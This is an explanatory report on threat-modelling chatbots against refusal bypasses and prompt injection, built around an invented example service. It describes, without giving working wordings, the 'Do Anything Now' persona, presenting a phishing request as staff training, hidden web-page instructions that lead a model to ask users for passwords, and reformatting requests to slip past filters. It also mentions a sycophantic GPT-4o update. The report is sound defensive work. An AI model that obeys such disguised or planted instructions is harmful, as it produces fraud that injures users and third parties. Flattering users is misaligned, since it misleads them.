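# Threat models for chatbots: planning for users who try to get past refusals

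## What a threat model is, and what it means to bypass a refusal

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, from whom, against which attacks, and what its makers do about each attack. Software companies have written them for more than two decades, typically for programs that guard valuable things such as a bank's records or a shop's customer accounts. Unlike those programs, a chatbot uses a large language model to respond to what a user types, and its developer trains it to decline some requests, such as questions about bomb-making. Some users then look for wordings that make it comply anyway. A wording that succeeds is popularly called a jailbreak, or more plainly a refusal bypass.

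### The parts of a threat model

Most of the vocabulary of threat modeling predates chatbots. *Threat Modeling Web Applications* (Meier, Mackman and Wastell, 2005), a guide that Microsoft has since retired, defines five terms that are still useful. An asset is a resource of value. A threat is an undesired event that might damage an asset, whether or not anyone intends it. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and an attack is an action that uses one or more vulnerabilities to bring the threat about. A countermeasure addresses the conditions behind a threat to lower the probability of attacks or the impact of threats. The threat itself remains, so it can stay on a team's list long after the team has dealt with it.

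OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, adds entry points, the places where a potential attacker could interact with the application. A chatbot's main entry point is the box that every user types into, which a team cannot close without shutting down the product. Uploaded files and web pages are also entry points if the chatbot reads them.

For a chatbot, the threat might be that a stranger obtains working malware from the model. The vulnerability might be that the model recognises requests for malware better in English than in some other languages. The attack would then be a request in one of those languages, and the countermeasure a second model that checks every answer for malicious code before the user sees it. The asset is harder to name because, as Meier and his co-authors pointed out, it depends on who is looking. A business may value its data or its reputation,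 while to an attacker the asset could be the ability to misuse the application. The attacker's view is more useful for refusal bypasses, because the attacker usually wants to use one of the model's capabilities.

A refusal bypass can also harm someone who has never used the chatbot, even while the chatbot runs normally and every account stays intact. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium's security group, separates threats to a system, such as a stolen password database, from threats that occur through it, such as a refusal bypass. The guide recommends asking who is harmed when something goes wrong. A team that asks only what could break inside its own software will miss most of those people.

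Authorities disagree on whether threat modelling is a form of risk assessment. The glossary entry *threat modeling* from NIST, the American standards institute, says that it is, and that it covers both the attack and the defence side of a system. W3C holds that a threat model can inform a risk assessment but does not itself involve scoring. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from the consultancy Shostack + Associates, similarly separates threat modelling, which finds what can go wrong, from risk management, which weighs likelihood and impact. This separation makes sense for a chatbot because nobody has good figures for how often a new kind of bypass will occur, and a team that insists on a number for each threat will tend to leave out those it cannot number. It is better to list the threats first and rate them afterwards.

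### The four questions

Adam Shostack, the founder of that consultancy, reduced the work to four questions in his 2014 book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. The book's introductory advice to readers, which stands online as Packt's *How To Use This Book*, has "What are you building?" as the first of them. He has since changed the wording. The current questions, each with the work it calls for, are:

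- "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, or the part of it that is changing.
- "What can go wrong?" The team lists the threats.
- "What are we going to do about it?" Each threat on the list gets a response.
- "Did we do a good job?" The team checks its own work.

"Working on" deliberately replaced "building". Shostack (2024) argues in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that "building" pushes a team towards analysing the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change, whereas "working on" keeps attention on what the team is changing now. A team that adds web search to an existing chatbot can start with web search. "We" replaced "you" because "you" was a consultant's word and set security staff apart from everyone else. "We" also requires participants to say who they are and what they control. This matters for chatbots because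 one company often trains the model and another builds the service, and the second company usually cannot retrain the model it rents.

The second question is deliberately open-ended. Security specialists can use checklists such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types, but Shostack also wants answers from people who have never heard of these checklists. His firm's beginner's guide suggests asking who the intended user is, what the intended use is, whether an unintended user could get access, and whether someone could use the system in an unintended way. The last of these comes close to describing a refusal bypass.

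For the third question, Shostack lists four responses to a threat, which are to mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. A chatbot's operator can mitigate a threat by adding a filter, or eliminate it by removing a feature such as file upload. The operator transfers a threat when the developer takes on the repair under contract. Accepting a threat is often reasonable, since a bypass that yields only crude jokes may not be worth a week of an engineer's time. Shostack adds that a decision against a measure is also a result. In his example, which also suits chatbots, a team might consider collecting pictures of identity documents at sign-up and conclude that the burden of securing them outweighs the gain.

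The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, rewords the fourth question as "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack concedes that this softer version helps organisations that are just starting, but objects that it draws attention away from the longer view because "good enough" is hard to assess. He would rather have a team also ask, over time, whether outside testers and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems. A chatbot team needs to answer both versions. It can never show that no bypass exists, so it has to decide in advance what would count as enough (Meier and colleagues called such tests of completeness "exit criteria") and then watch whether that standard holds up after release.

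The Threat Modeling Manifesto also lists "admiration for the problem" as a bad habit, and it is a hazard here. Bypasses are entertaining to collect, and a team can gather several hundred without changing the product.

### Three meanings of the same term

In AI, "threat model" can mean three different things, one of which is the design exercise above.

In machine learning papers, "threat model" usually means an assumed attacker. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) treats "threat model" and "attacker model" as synonyms and describes the attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from the white-box case, in which the attacker has the complete model, including all its parameters, to the black-box case, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. A black-box attacker may have unlimited queries or only a few. *Towards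 more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) describes capabilities as what the attacker can alter, such as the model's training data or the inputs it later receives.

An assumption of this kind lets other researchers judge a result, but Serban and colleagues warn that the attacker is hypothetical and may have no bearing on any real one. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* notes that research often treats an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent. Actual users may have partial knowledge, such as which family of models a chatbot belongs to and a guess at some of its hidden instructions. When a paper reports that a defence stopped every attack, the finding holds for the attacker in the paper, so a team has to check how closely that attacker resembles its own users before relying on the finding.

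Writers on the risks of advanced AI use "threat model" to mean an account of how harm comes about. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. In his own threat model, many harms, including disinformation and cyberattacks, make one another worse. Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, define a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. They cite the researcher Rohin Shah's view that it should ideally explain both how people come to build general AI and how that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. A refusal bypass could be one event in such a story. For instance, Bales considers the possibility that future language models might advise groups that could not otherwise develop biological weapons. But these threat models describe the course of world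 events, and an engineer cannot complete one before releasing a product.

From here on, "threat model" means the written result of the design exercise. The attacker that research papers assume is one part of it.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Refusals have several origins, and to the user they can look identical.

The deepest of these is training. A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it, and at that stage it has no settled habit of declining requests. The developer adds the habit later, in post-training, using example conversations and judgements about which of two replies is better. The result is a tendency spread across the model's parameters, not a list of forbidden topics that someone could open and correct. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes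 training as approximating the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse from a limited set of examples. Better data can sharpen the boundary, but no model generalises perfectly, so it will answer some requests it should refuse and refuse some it should answer. A harmless question about household chemicals, for example, may be refused.

The operator, the company that builds a service on the model, then adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of every conversation, for example to keep a shop's assistant on the subject of the shop. The model reads these instructions as text, along with everything else, and how far it follows them again depends on training. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise operators to assume that users may recover the system prompt and to keep secrets out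 of it.

Developers can also add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check what goes into the chatbot or what comes out, and can block it. Some classifiers read the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. According to CNAS, a harmful request then has to get past several machine-learning systems instead of one. Classifiers can also fail. Natanzi and Tang observe that attackers get past filters by changing a request's formatting or language while preserving its meaning, and conclude that filtering by words alone is fragile.

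When a chatbot answers a request it should have refused, who has to fix the problem depends on the cause. The developer is responsible if the model's trained habit of refusing failed, and the operator is responsible if the standing instructions were careless. A report that records only that the chatbot answered doesn't give a team enough information to know which of them to contact.

### What counts as a bypass

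A refusal bypass is an input that gets a chatbot to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. This definition excludes some cases that people often count as bypasses. If a chatbot answers a harmful question because nobody decided that it should refuse, the rules are at fault and the user has not bypassed anything. In prompt injection, the chatbot obeys instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or file. This can produce the same prohibited answer, but the user may be the victim.

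Bypasses differ most in how many prohibited behaviours they unlock. A narrow bypass unlocks one or a few, while a universal bypass unlocks a whole class, typically because the same added text works with any request. The early "Do Anything Now" prompt was universal. It asked the first ChatGPT to play a persona free of its rules, and it worked with almost any prohibited request.

This distinction affects how much protection a team can promise. CNAS reports that by January 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a defence that testers had attacked for more than 1,700 hours, in 198,000 attempts, finding narrow bypasses but no universal one. That result is a precedent for making universal bypasses rare and difficult, but stopping every narrow bypass would go beyond what Anthropic achieved.

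A narrow bypass can still be harmful, because the harm also depends on what the unlocked behaviour lets someone do. According to the same analysis, US officials heard in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic described the finding as potentially narrow and non-universal. The Commerce Department nevertheless barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off public access.

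### The example service and its documents

From here on, this report applies the method to a single chatbot, the example service, whose details are all invented. It is a public, general-purpose assistant with 1,000,000 conversations a day. Anyone can sign up free with an e-mail address. Users can upload files, and the assistant can search the web. The operator rents the model from a developer, so it controls the standing instructions, the accounts and any filters of its own, but has to ask the developer for changes to the model's training.

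These facts constrain the plan. Because sign-up is free, a user whose account the operator closes can soon be back with another address. At this volume, even rare events happen daily. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a successful bypass (again an invented rate), there would be ten a day, and no staff of reviewers could read a million conversations a day to find them.

The team has seven documents to produce, in this order.

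| Document | What it contains | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| System diagram | Components, data flows, entry points, and the trust boundaries where data passes between parties trusted to different degrees | What are we working on? |
| Use list | Intended, unintended and prohibited uses | What are we working on? |
| Attacker profiles | Who is likely to try, with their goals, knowledge and capabilities | What can go wrong? |
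| Failure list | The ways refusals fail, and the harm that follows from each | What can go wrong? |
| Severity ratings | How serious each kind of bypass is, on a scale fixed beforehand | What are we going to do about it? |
| Test record | How much effort a bypass takes, and for which attacker | Did we do a good job? |
| Response plan | The defences chosen, the handling of reports, and the dates and events that trigger a revision | What are we going to do about it? |

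None of these documents has to be long. W3C prefers a manageable set of well-chosen threats to an exhaustive catalogue, arguing that people cannot work through or maintain hundreds of entries, and advises against presenting threats as one enormous spreadsheet. Its editors also favour publishing threat models so that outsiders can point out what is missing. They respond to the worry that publication teaches attackers by saying that few attackers will read the document and change their behaviour. This is persuasive for a web standard and for most of the seven documents above, but much weaker for the failure list and the test record if these contain wordings that still work, since an attacker could copy them into the text box. The example service's team can publish the kinds of failure and keep the wordings private.

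## Drawing the system and its trust boundaries

The team first draws the system, usually as a data flow diagram in which boxes represent components and arrows represent the data moving between them. In *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on threat modelling for language models, Shostack (2026) argues that these diagrams need no new symbols for an AI component. They still need trust boundaries. Shostack recalls that one of his students called a language model's diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries, which the class had already discussed.

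### One conversation, from message to log

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes companies that train their own model, those that run a model from elsewhere, and those that call a model through an API, a connection between one company's software and another's. The example service calls its model through an API, so every conversation passes from the operator's computers to the developer's.

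Suppose a user uploads a tenancy agreement and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent. The operator's server combines its standing instructions, any earlier messages, the text of the file and the new question. An input classifier checks the combined text and the model reads it. Because the answer depends on local law, the model requests a web search. The search tool, which is ordinary software, fetches three pages, and the server adds their text to the conversation. The model then writes an answer, an output classifier checks it, the user sees it, and the operator logs a copy.

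The drawing also has to include people who never signed up for the service. In this conversation, they are the landlord and the people who wrote the three pages. In other conversations, they could be anyone a user deceives, threatens or injures with the help of an answer. No arrow leads from the landlord into the service, so a team that draws only what the arrows connect will leave him out.

| Text that crosses a boundary | Who controls it | What that party may decide |
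|---|---|---|
| Training, and any messages the developer adds | The developer | The limits that nobody else can lift |
| Standing instructions | The operator | The assistant's subject, manner and tools, within the developer's limits |
| Typed messages | The user | The task, within both sets of limits |
| Uploaded files | Whoever wrote them, often not the user | Nothing; they are material to work on |
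| Web pages | Their authors, whom the operator does not know | Nothing; they are material to work on |
| Search requests | The model, influenced by all the text above | Which pages to fetch |
| Classifier verdicts | Whoever runs the classifier | Whether a message or an answer goes through |
| Log entries | The user and the model, whose words they contain | Nothing; staff treat them as evidence |
| Answers that leave the service | The user, who can copy them anywhere | How to use them; the people affected have no say |

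Users often upload files that they did not write, such as a tenancy agreement from a landlord. The service cannot determine who wrote a file, so it is safest to treat every file as if a stranger wrote it. The log also contains strangers' text, so if a reviewer asks a second language model to summarise it, any attacker's words in the log reach that model too.

### Who may instruct the model

The third column depends on an order of authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) provides one by assigning a level to every instruction, with higher levels overriding lower ones. "Root" rules come only from the document, and no message can override them. "System" rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them, for instance by the user's age. "Developer" instructions rank next, followed by "user" instructions. "Guidelines" are defaults that even a hint in the context can override. The model's own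 earlier answers, the output of tools, and quoted or untrusted text have no authority.

OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds an application on the model, which this report calls the operator. An operator's system prompt, despite its name, therefore ranks at OpenAI's "developer" level, and OpenAI reserves the "system" level for itself.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, the companies that build applications direct them within those limits, and users steer the model within both. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI did move one relevant rule, that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions,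 from root to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The change matters little for an assistant that can only search the web, but an operator whose assistant sends e-mails or deletes files should look at the rule again.

The order also affects what a team should count as a bypass. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* contrasts two requests. A user who wants help making a bomb runs into a hard safety limit, while a user who asks the model to "roast" them can generally override a weaker default against abuse. The rules allow the second request, so a team that records the resulting insults as a refusal bypass is counting ordinary use as a failure.

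According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition makes an exception to the rule that tool output has no authority. Models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Some exception is necessary because a user who asks for help with the steps on a government web page wants the model to take those steps seriously. But this exception makes the boundary around web pages depend on the model's judgement in each conversation.

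The published order of authority describes what OpenAI intends. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the company's statement that current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. The team should therefore label the order as an aim on its drawing and keep it separate from controls that ordinary software enforces.

An operator may not see everything the model reads or writes, either. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI may insert system messages that its customers do not know about, and it may withhold the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Under similar terms, the example service's log would hold only part of the evidence after a failure, and the operator would have to ask the developer for the rest.

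### STRIDE on the example service

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. Each of its six types of threat defeats a property that a secure system should have. A team goes along the arrows of its drawing and tries each type in turn. On the example service this could produce the following:

- Spoofing defeats authenticity. A user lays out part of a message to look like the operator's standing instructions, and the model follows it as if the operator had written it.
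- Tampering defeats integrity. A stranger edits a public page that the search tool often fetches, and the answers to other people's questions change.
- Repudiation means that someone can deny an action and nobody can prove otherwise. A screenshot of a dangerous answer circulates, the user named in it says it is a forgery, and the operator has no log to settle the matter.
- Information disclosure defeats confidentiality. Hidden text on a web page leads the model to put a line from the user's uploaded contract into its next search request, which goes to an outside company.
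- Denial of service defeats availability. Someone fills pages about a common illness with text that sets off the output classifier, and the assistant stops answering questions about that illness.
- Elevation of privilege defeats authorisation. A user gets the model to drop a restriction that only the operator may lift.

The last type, elevation of privilege, is the closest match to a refusal bypass, though not an exact one. In ordinary software, an attacker who elevates their privileges gains rights that some other account already has, such as the administrator's. But a user who gets past one of OpenAI's root rules obtains something that no operator could have authorised.

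Several groups have published such exercises. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* adapts STRIDE to a medical system, beginning with a data flow diagram and its security boundaries. It then looks for adversarial, conversational and conventional threats together, because an attacker can combine them in a single campaign. *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems*, from the security company Sophos, lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering. A team could disagree about which category is right, but Shostack recommends using such categories to prompt ideas, since a team may find a real threat that doesn't clearly fit any of them.

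The largest exercise is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), which built a grid of four targets by six techniques, grounded in STRIDE, from 932 security studies. Of the 507 entries in its underlying catalogue, 401 came from the studies and 106, about a fifth, came from threat modelling. A team that only collects published attacks could miss entries like those 106.

STRIDE has a more serious gap for a chatbot, which is that a user can harm someone without violating any property it protects. Suppose a user with a valid account asks the example service to find out where a former colleague now works and when her office opens. The assistant searches public pages and writes an accurate summary, and the user then waits for her outside the building. Every property that STRIDE protects has held: the account is genuine, nobody has altered any data, the log is complete, the pages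 were already public, the service stayed up, and the user did only what the account allowed. Summaries of public pages are also permitted output. The person harmed appears on the drawing only if the team has included people outside the service.

PHANTOM-B, Shostack's companion to STRIDE for systems that call a language model, only partly closes this gap. Its eight prompts are prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. They cover failures that STRIDE handles poorly, such as an operator who acts on invented facts. None of them covers a user who gets a correct answer without tricking the model and uses it to hurt someone. The team should therefore also ask, for each arrow that leaves the service, who could be harmed if the answer is exactly what the user wanted.

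### Telling a bypass from prompt injection

Security writers often use "prompt injection" for two problems. Shostack calls hostile text typed into a chatbot "direct" prompt injection, and hostile text in an image, document or website "indirect". Both exploit the same weakness in the model, but for planning it is more useful to ask who attacks and who is harmed.

In a refusal bypass, the attacker is the user. The victim is often an outsider, such as the target of a fraud, but can also be the user, as when someone obtains instructions for self-harm. In prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the victim is commonly the user or the operator. OpenAI's documents have moved towards this division. The 2025 edition put a model misled by a website under "misaligned goals", along with a model that misunderstands a request to tidy a desktop and deletes the files. According to thezvi, the 2026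 edition lists third-party manipulation separately from harmful instructions by users or developers.

The entry point alone is not enough to tell a bypass attempt from an injection. Hostile text in an uploaded file arrives by the same arrow in both cases, but it is a bypass attempt if the user wrote it and an injection if the user downloaded the file in good faith.

A single incident can be both a prompt injection and a refusal bypass. Suppose someone hides instructions in a web page that tell any chatbot reading it to warn the user of a security problem and ask for their password. The model would normally refuse to write such a message, so the attacker disguises the request to get past the refusal. A user of the example service then asks for a summary of the page and receives a convincing request for their password. This is prompt injection because an outsider's text has taken over the conversation,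 and it is a refusal bypass because the model has produced a fraudulent message that its safeguards were meant to prevent. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as the first step of a seven-step attack and privilege escalation as the second. The bypass in this example would be the second step.

Closing an account is reasonable when a user keeps attempting bypasses, but in the password case it would punish the victim and leave the page in place for the next user. To tell the cases apart, the operator has to log whether each piece of text came from the user, a file or a web page.

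### Where the software analogy fails

The chatbot described so far resembles other software. It has components, entry points and boundaries, and a stolen password database would be as serious for its operator as for any other. But the model differs from other software in four ways, and each affects what a team can promise.

Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Shostack compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which a program runs text typed by a visitor as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no equally firm separation. An application can label each message with its source, as OpenAI's does, but only training makes the model follow the labels. Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable" for this reason. In his example,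 a model that approves staff expenses receives a claim containing a folksy story about the wisdom of overlooking small policy breaches. The story contains no command for a filter to detect, yet he expects a 2026 model with no other controls to approve the claim. The firmest limits on a chatbot's tools are therefore outside the model.

The same input can also succeed once and fail the next time, because a language model usually generates its answer with some randomness. Suppose a prompt gets past refusals in one of every 20 tries on average. An engineer who tests it once will most likely see a refusal and may close the report. A user who tries it 50 times has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent. Shostack notes that debugging is also harder because a model's output is difficult to reproduce.

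Part of the specification is unwritten. A programmer can usually identify a bug by comparing what the program did with what its specification required, but OpenAI says that its public *Model Spec* may not include every detail, and its rules require the model to respect a rule's implied intent as well as its wording. Two careful reviewers can therefore disagree about whether an answer broke the rules. For example, a historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use, and the request alone doesn't show which of them is asking. The model may also depart from the specification where the text is clear. *SpecEval (2025)*, an audit of models against their developers' published specifications, cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification.

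Finally, a fix usually stops one technique without stopping others of the same class. When a programmer corrects a faulty check in ordinary code, the correction applies to every input that reaches the check. Retraining a model on a reported wording, or adding that wording to a filter, deals with only that wording and some similar ones. Users can still rephrase the request in more ways than anyone can list. Conventional software has stubborn classes of fault too, but programmers know how to write code that prevents many of them, including SQL injection. No one has found an equivalent for refusals. Shostack describes the best available defences for language models as "probabilistic, rather than reliable".

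### Whether any finite set of guardrails can be complete

There is even a mathematical argument that completeness is impossible. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), was published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. It adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement.

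The argument makes four main assumptions. First, everything an AI system does is computation on strings of symbols. Second, a guardrail is a "checker", a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Third, prompts can have any length, and computing power is unlimited. Fourth, the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because padding a blocked prompt with harmless text produces a longer one that is just as unacceptable.

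For any whole number *n*, the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true of infinitely many prompts *x* that the policy blocks, because only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. A search program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, and then output that *x*. The program would consist of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits (20 bits when *n* is a million), so for a large enough *n* it would be shorter than *n* bits. If it ever found a proof, it would contradict the proven statement by outputting *x*. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any *x* when *n* is that large, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

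This reasoning does not fully support the announcement's claims. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, which has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful or whether the chatbot would answer it. *x* is also, by definition, a prompt that the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the paper gives no step that connects the two.

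The theorem applies even to a chatbot that refuses every message, because its policy is finite and blocks infinitely many prompts, yet nobody can get a prohibited answer out of it. To prove that useful chatbots always have bypasses, Vassilev would also need to require that the chatbot answer legitimate requests, and then show that no program can perfectly separate these from prohibited ones. He argues informally that no program can, because language is endlessly ambiguous and any set of rules is finite. That is a plausible observation about language, but it does not follow from Gödel.

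Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the prohibited ones would in principle be a finite guardrail with no gaps. He excludes such a list by assuming far fewer rules than prompts. But one rule can cover many prompts, so having fewer rules than prompts does not by itself leave a gap. He also remarks, surely correctly, that testing every prompt would take more resources than exist on Earth.

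Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems of this kind in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application. They also concluded that deduction-based results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. Whether or not these theorems apply, a chatbot team should plan without such a guarantee, and experience is a better reason to do so. Vassilev himself cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

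Even if every useful chatbot has a bypass, the theorem gives no estimate of how long it takes to find one, how much skill the search requires, or how much harm the answer would do. Vassilev points out that his proof contains no method for finding bypasses, and that new rules make attackers' work harder because old prompts may stop working. His conclusion is therefore compatible with the fact that testers found no universal bypass of Anthropic's defence. NIST reports that he advises constantly searching for new bypasses, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The goal is to ensure that finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

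That goal is harder to reach for a public chatbot than it sounds, because once one person finds a bypass, others can copy it with almost no effort. Vassilev observes that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone soon exploits it in others that share it. Suppose a skilled attacker spends 200 hours (an invented figure) finding a wording that works against the example service, then posts it on a forum. The next thousand users need a minute each. Getting past the refusal becomes harder for them again only when the operator or the developer blocks that wording, so how quickly they block it matters as much as how hard it was to find.

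## Writing down intended, unintended and prohibited uses

A team has to list the intended, unintended and prohibited uses of its assistant before it lists attacks, because an answer is only a bypass if the assistant was supposed to refuse. Suppose a tester reports that the example service explained how to open a cheap padlock without its key. One engineer calls this a bypass, while another considers it a normal answer to someone locked out of a shed. They can't settle the disagreement because the team never wrote down whether the assistant should refuse such questions.

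In conventional software, a security policy settles such disputes. If a company's policy allows only payroll staff to open salary files, a salesman who opens one has breached it, whether he guessed a password or found the folder unlocked. A program can check every access against the list of permitted staff. A chatbot's usage policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with the service, serves the same purpose and is the closest thing the team has to a specification for refusals. But it sorts requests by what they would help someone do, so a reviewer or a second language model has to compare each answer with the written rule, and the rule must be worded so that different reviewers read it the same way.

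The operator of a rented model can start from the developer's documentation. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model must tell the businesses that build on it which tasks the model is for and which acceptable use policies apply, according to the European Commission's online text of *Annex XII*. The operator can add its own rules within those limits, and it helps to record who made each rule, since only that party can change it.

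### Four kinds of use

An online garden shop might have an assistant that answers customers' questions. If a customer asks whether a hedge trimmer fits a battery he already owns, that is an intended use, and the assistant should answer.

The customer's daughter then asks the assistant to explain fractions for her homework. The shop didn't plan for this use, but it harms no one and the answer costs less than a penny. Limiting the assistant to gardening is a product design decision, and the shop can reasonably choose not to.

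Someone writes a script that sends a shop's assistant thousands of programming questions a day so that he doesn't have to pay for a model himself. The answers are harmless, but the shop has to pay for them. A limit on messages per customer deals with this kind of unintended use better than refusals do, since each question looks innocent by itself.

Another user asks for a fake product recall notice telling the shop's customers to send in their card numbers. This is a prohibited use, and the assistant should decline no matter who asks.

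A team that labels every request except the hedge trimmer one "misuse" will waste effort on homework requests and may misread its own tests. If a tester gets the assistant to talk about fractions, she has learned that the model follows the shop's standing instructions loosely. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model would write the fake recall, because the developer's training against fraud is a separate safeguard. A request's category also depends on the service. Homework help is an intended use of the example service, because it is a general-purpose assistant.

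### A misuse case for the example service

Software designers often describe intended uses as use cases, short step-by-step accounts of how someone reaches a goal with the program. In the 1990s the Norwegian researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl inverted the idea. Their misuse case follows a person who does something that the system should not allow. The full template has around twenty fields, and few teams need them all. One for the example service might read:

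- Name: fraudulent bank message.
- Misuser: someone who wants other people's log-in details and cannot write convincingly in their language.
- Rule: the assistant does not write messages that impersonate a real organisation to obtain money or log-in details.
- Precondition: a free account.
- Path: the user asks for a message in a bank's name, and the assistant declines. He asks again, presenting the text as material for staff training, and the assistant writes it. He copies the message and sends it to several thousand people from his own e-mail account.
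- Points where someone could stop him: the model's training, the classifier that checks answers, and a review of the account after the first refusal. Once he has copied the text, the operator can do nothing.
- People harmed: those who receive the message, and the bank.
- Legitimate twin: a bank's security officer who wants a realistic example for staff training.

The twin is an addition to the template. Critics of misuse cases have objected that the method does not connect the abuse with the legitimate behaviour around it, so it is unclear which misuse cases matter. Here the two are hard to tell apart because the security officer and the fraudster could type the same words. The team can partly separate them by changing what the assistant provides. A description of the warning signs in such messages serves the officer fairly well, but the fraudster still has to write the message himself.

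### How Anthropic sorts cyber requests

In cybersecurity, many permitted requests closely resemble prohibited ones. When Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 after its suspension, it published a detailed list of the cyber requests that the model's classifiers should and should not block. The list has four categories, divided largely by whether an answer would help attackers or defenders more.

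Prohibited uses are those that help attackers far more than defenders. Examples are ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies, denial of service, attacks on the systems that route internet traffic, and writing, improving or debugging malware. The classifiers should block all of these. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software or moving data out of a network, but it prohibits them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

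High-risk dual use covers acts that could do great harm but are also part of a security professional's ordinary work. Penetration testers, for instance, attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points. The category also includes writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), escaping from a virtual machine, and assessing the security of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems. Anthropic says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who does the work and under what authorisation. The company expects to block all of these uses until it has better ways of limiting access to "known good actors".

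Low-risk dual uses tend to be defensive. They include scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research, and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects the classifiers to allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction, as a safety margin against missing more dangerous ones.

Benign use has little or no potential for abuse. Anthropic lists secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents, teaching, and taking malware apart to see how it works. If the classifiers block one of these requests, the block is probably a mistake.

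Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, writes that each category has a different response. However, Anthropic says the classifiers should block both prohibited and high-risk dual use. The two differ in what may happen later, since verified professionals could one day regain access to the high-risk uses. A penetration tester with a genuine contract who gets past today's block has still found a bypass, even if she harms nobody, because her wording would also work for someone without a contract.

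Work on vulnerabilities falls into three of the four categories. Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified is benign, finding one that other widely available models can find is low-risk, and finding one that they cannot is high-risk. Anthropic starts from the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose flaws. It makes an exception for very complex flaws that only top experts can usually identify, because a bypass could give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. It also blocks automated exploit writing, since attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch.

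Judging a request's risk by what other models can do is sensible but hard to test. A request can move from high-risk to low-risk when another company releases a better model, even if the policy hasn't changed. A reviewer judging an old answer therefore needs to know what other models could do when it was given.

Anthropic also states that these classifiers do not cover fraud without malware, cheating in games, web scraping or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although all of these overlap with cybersecurity. Separate classifiers block some of them, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. Techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt are also out of scope. Anthropic does not try to prevent them and publishes its own system prompts. Stating this exclusion saves work, because nobody has to discuss whether a safeguard failed when someone reports extracting the system prompt.

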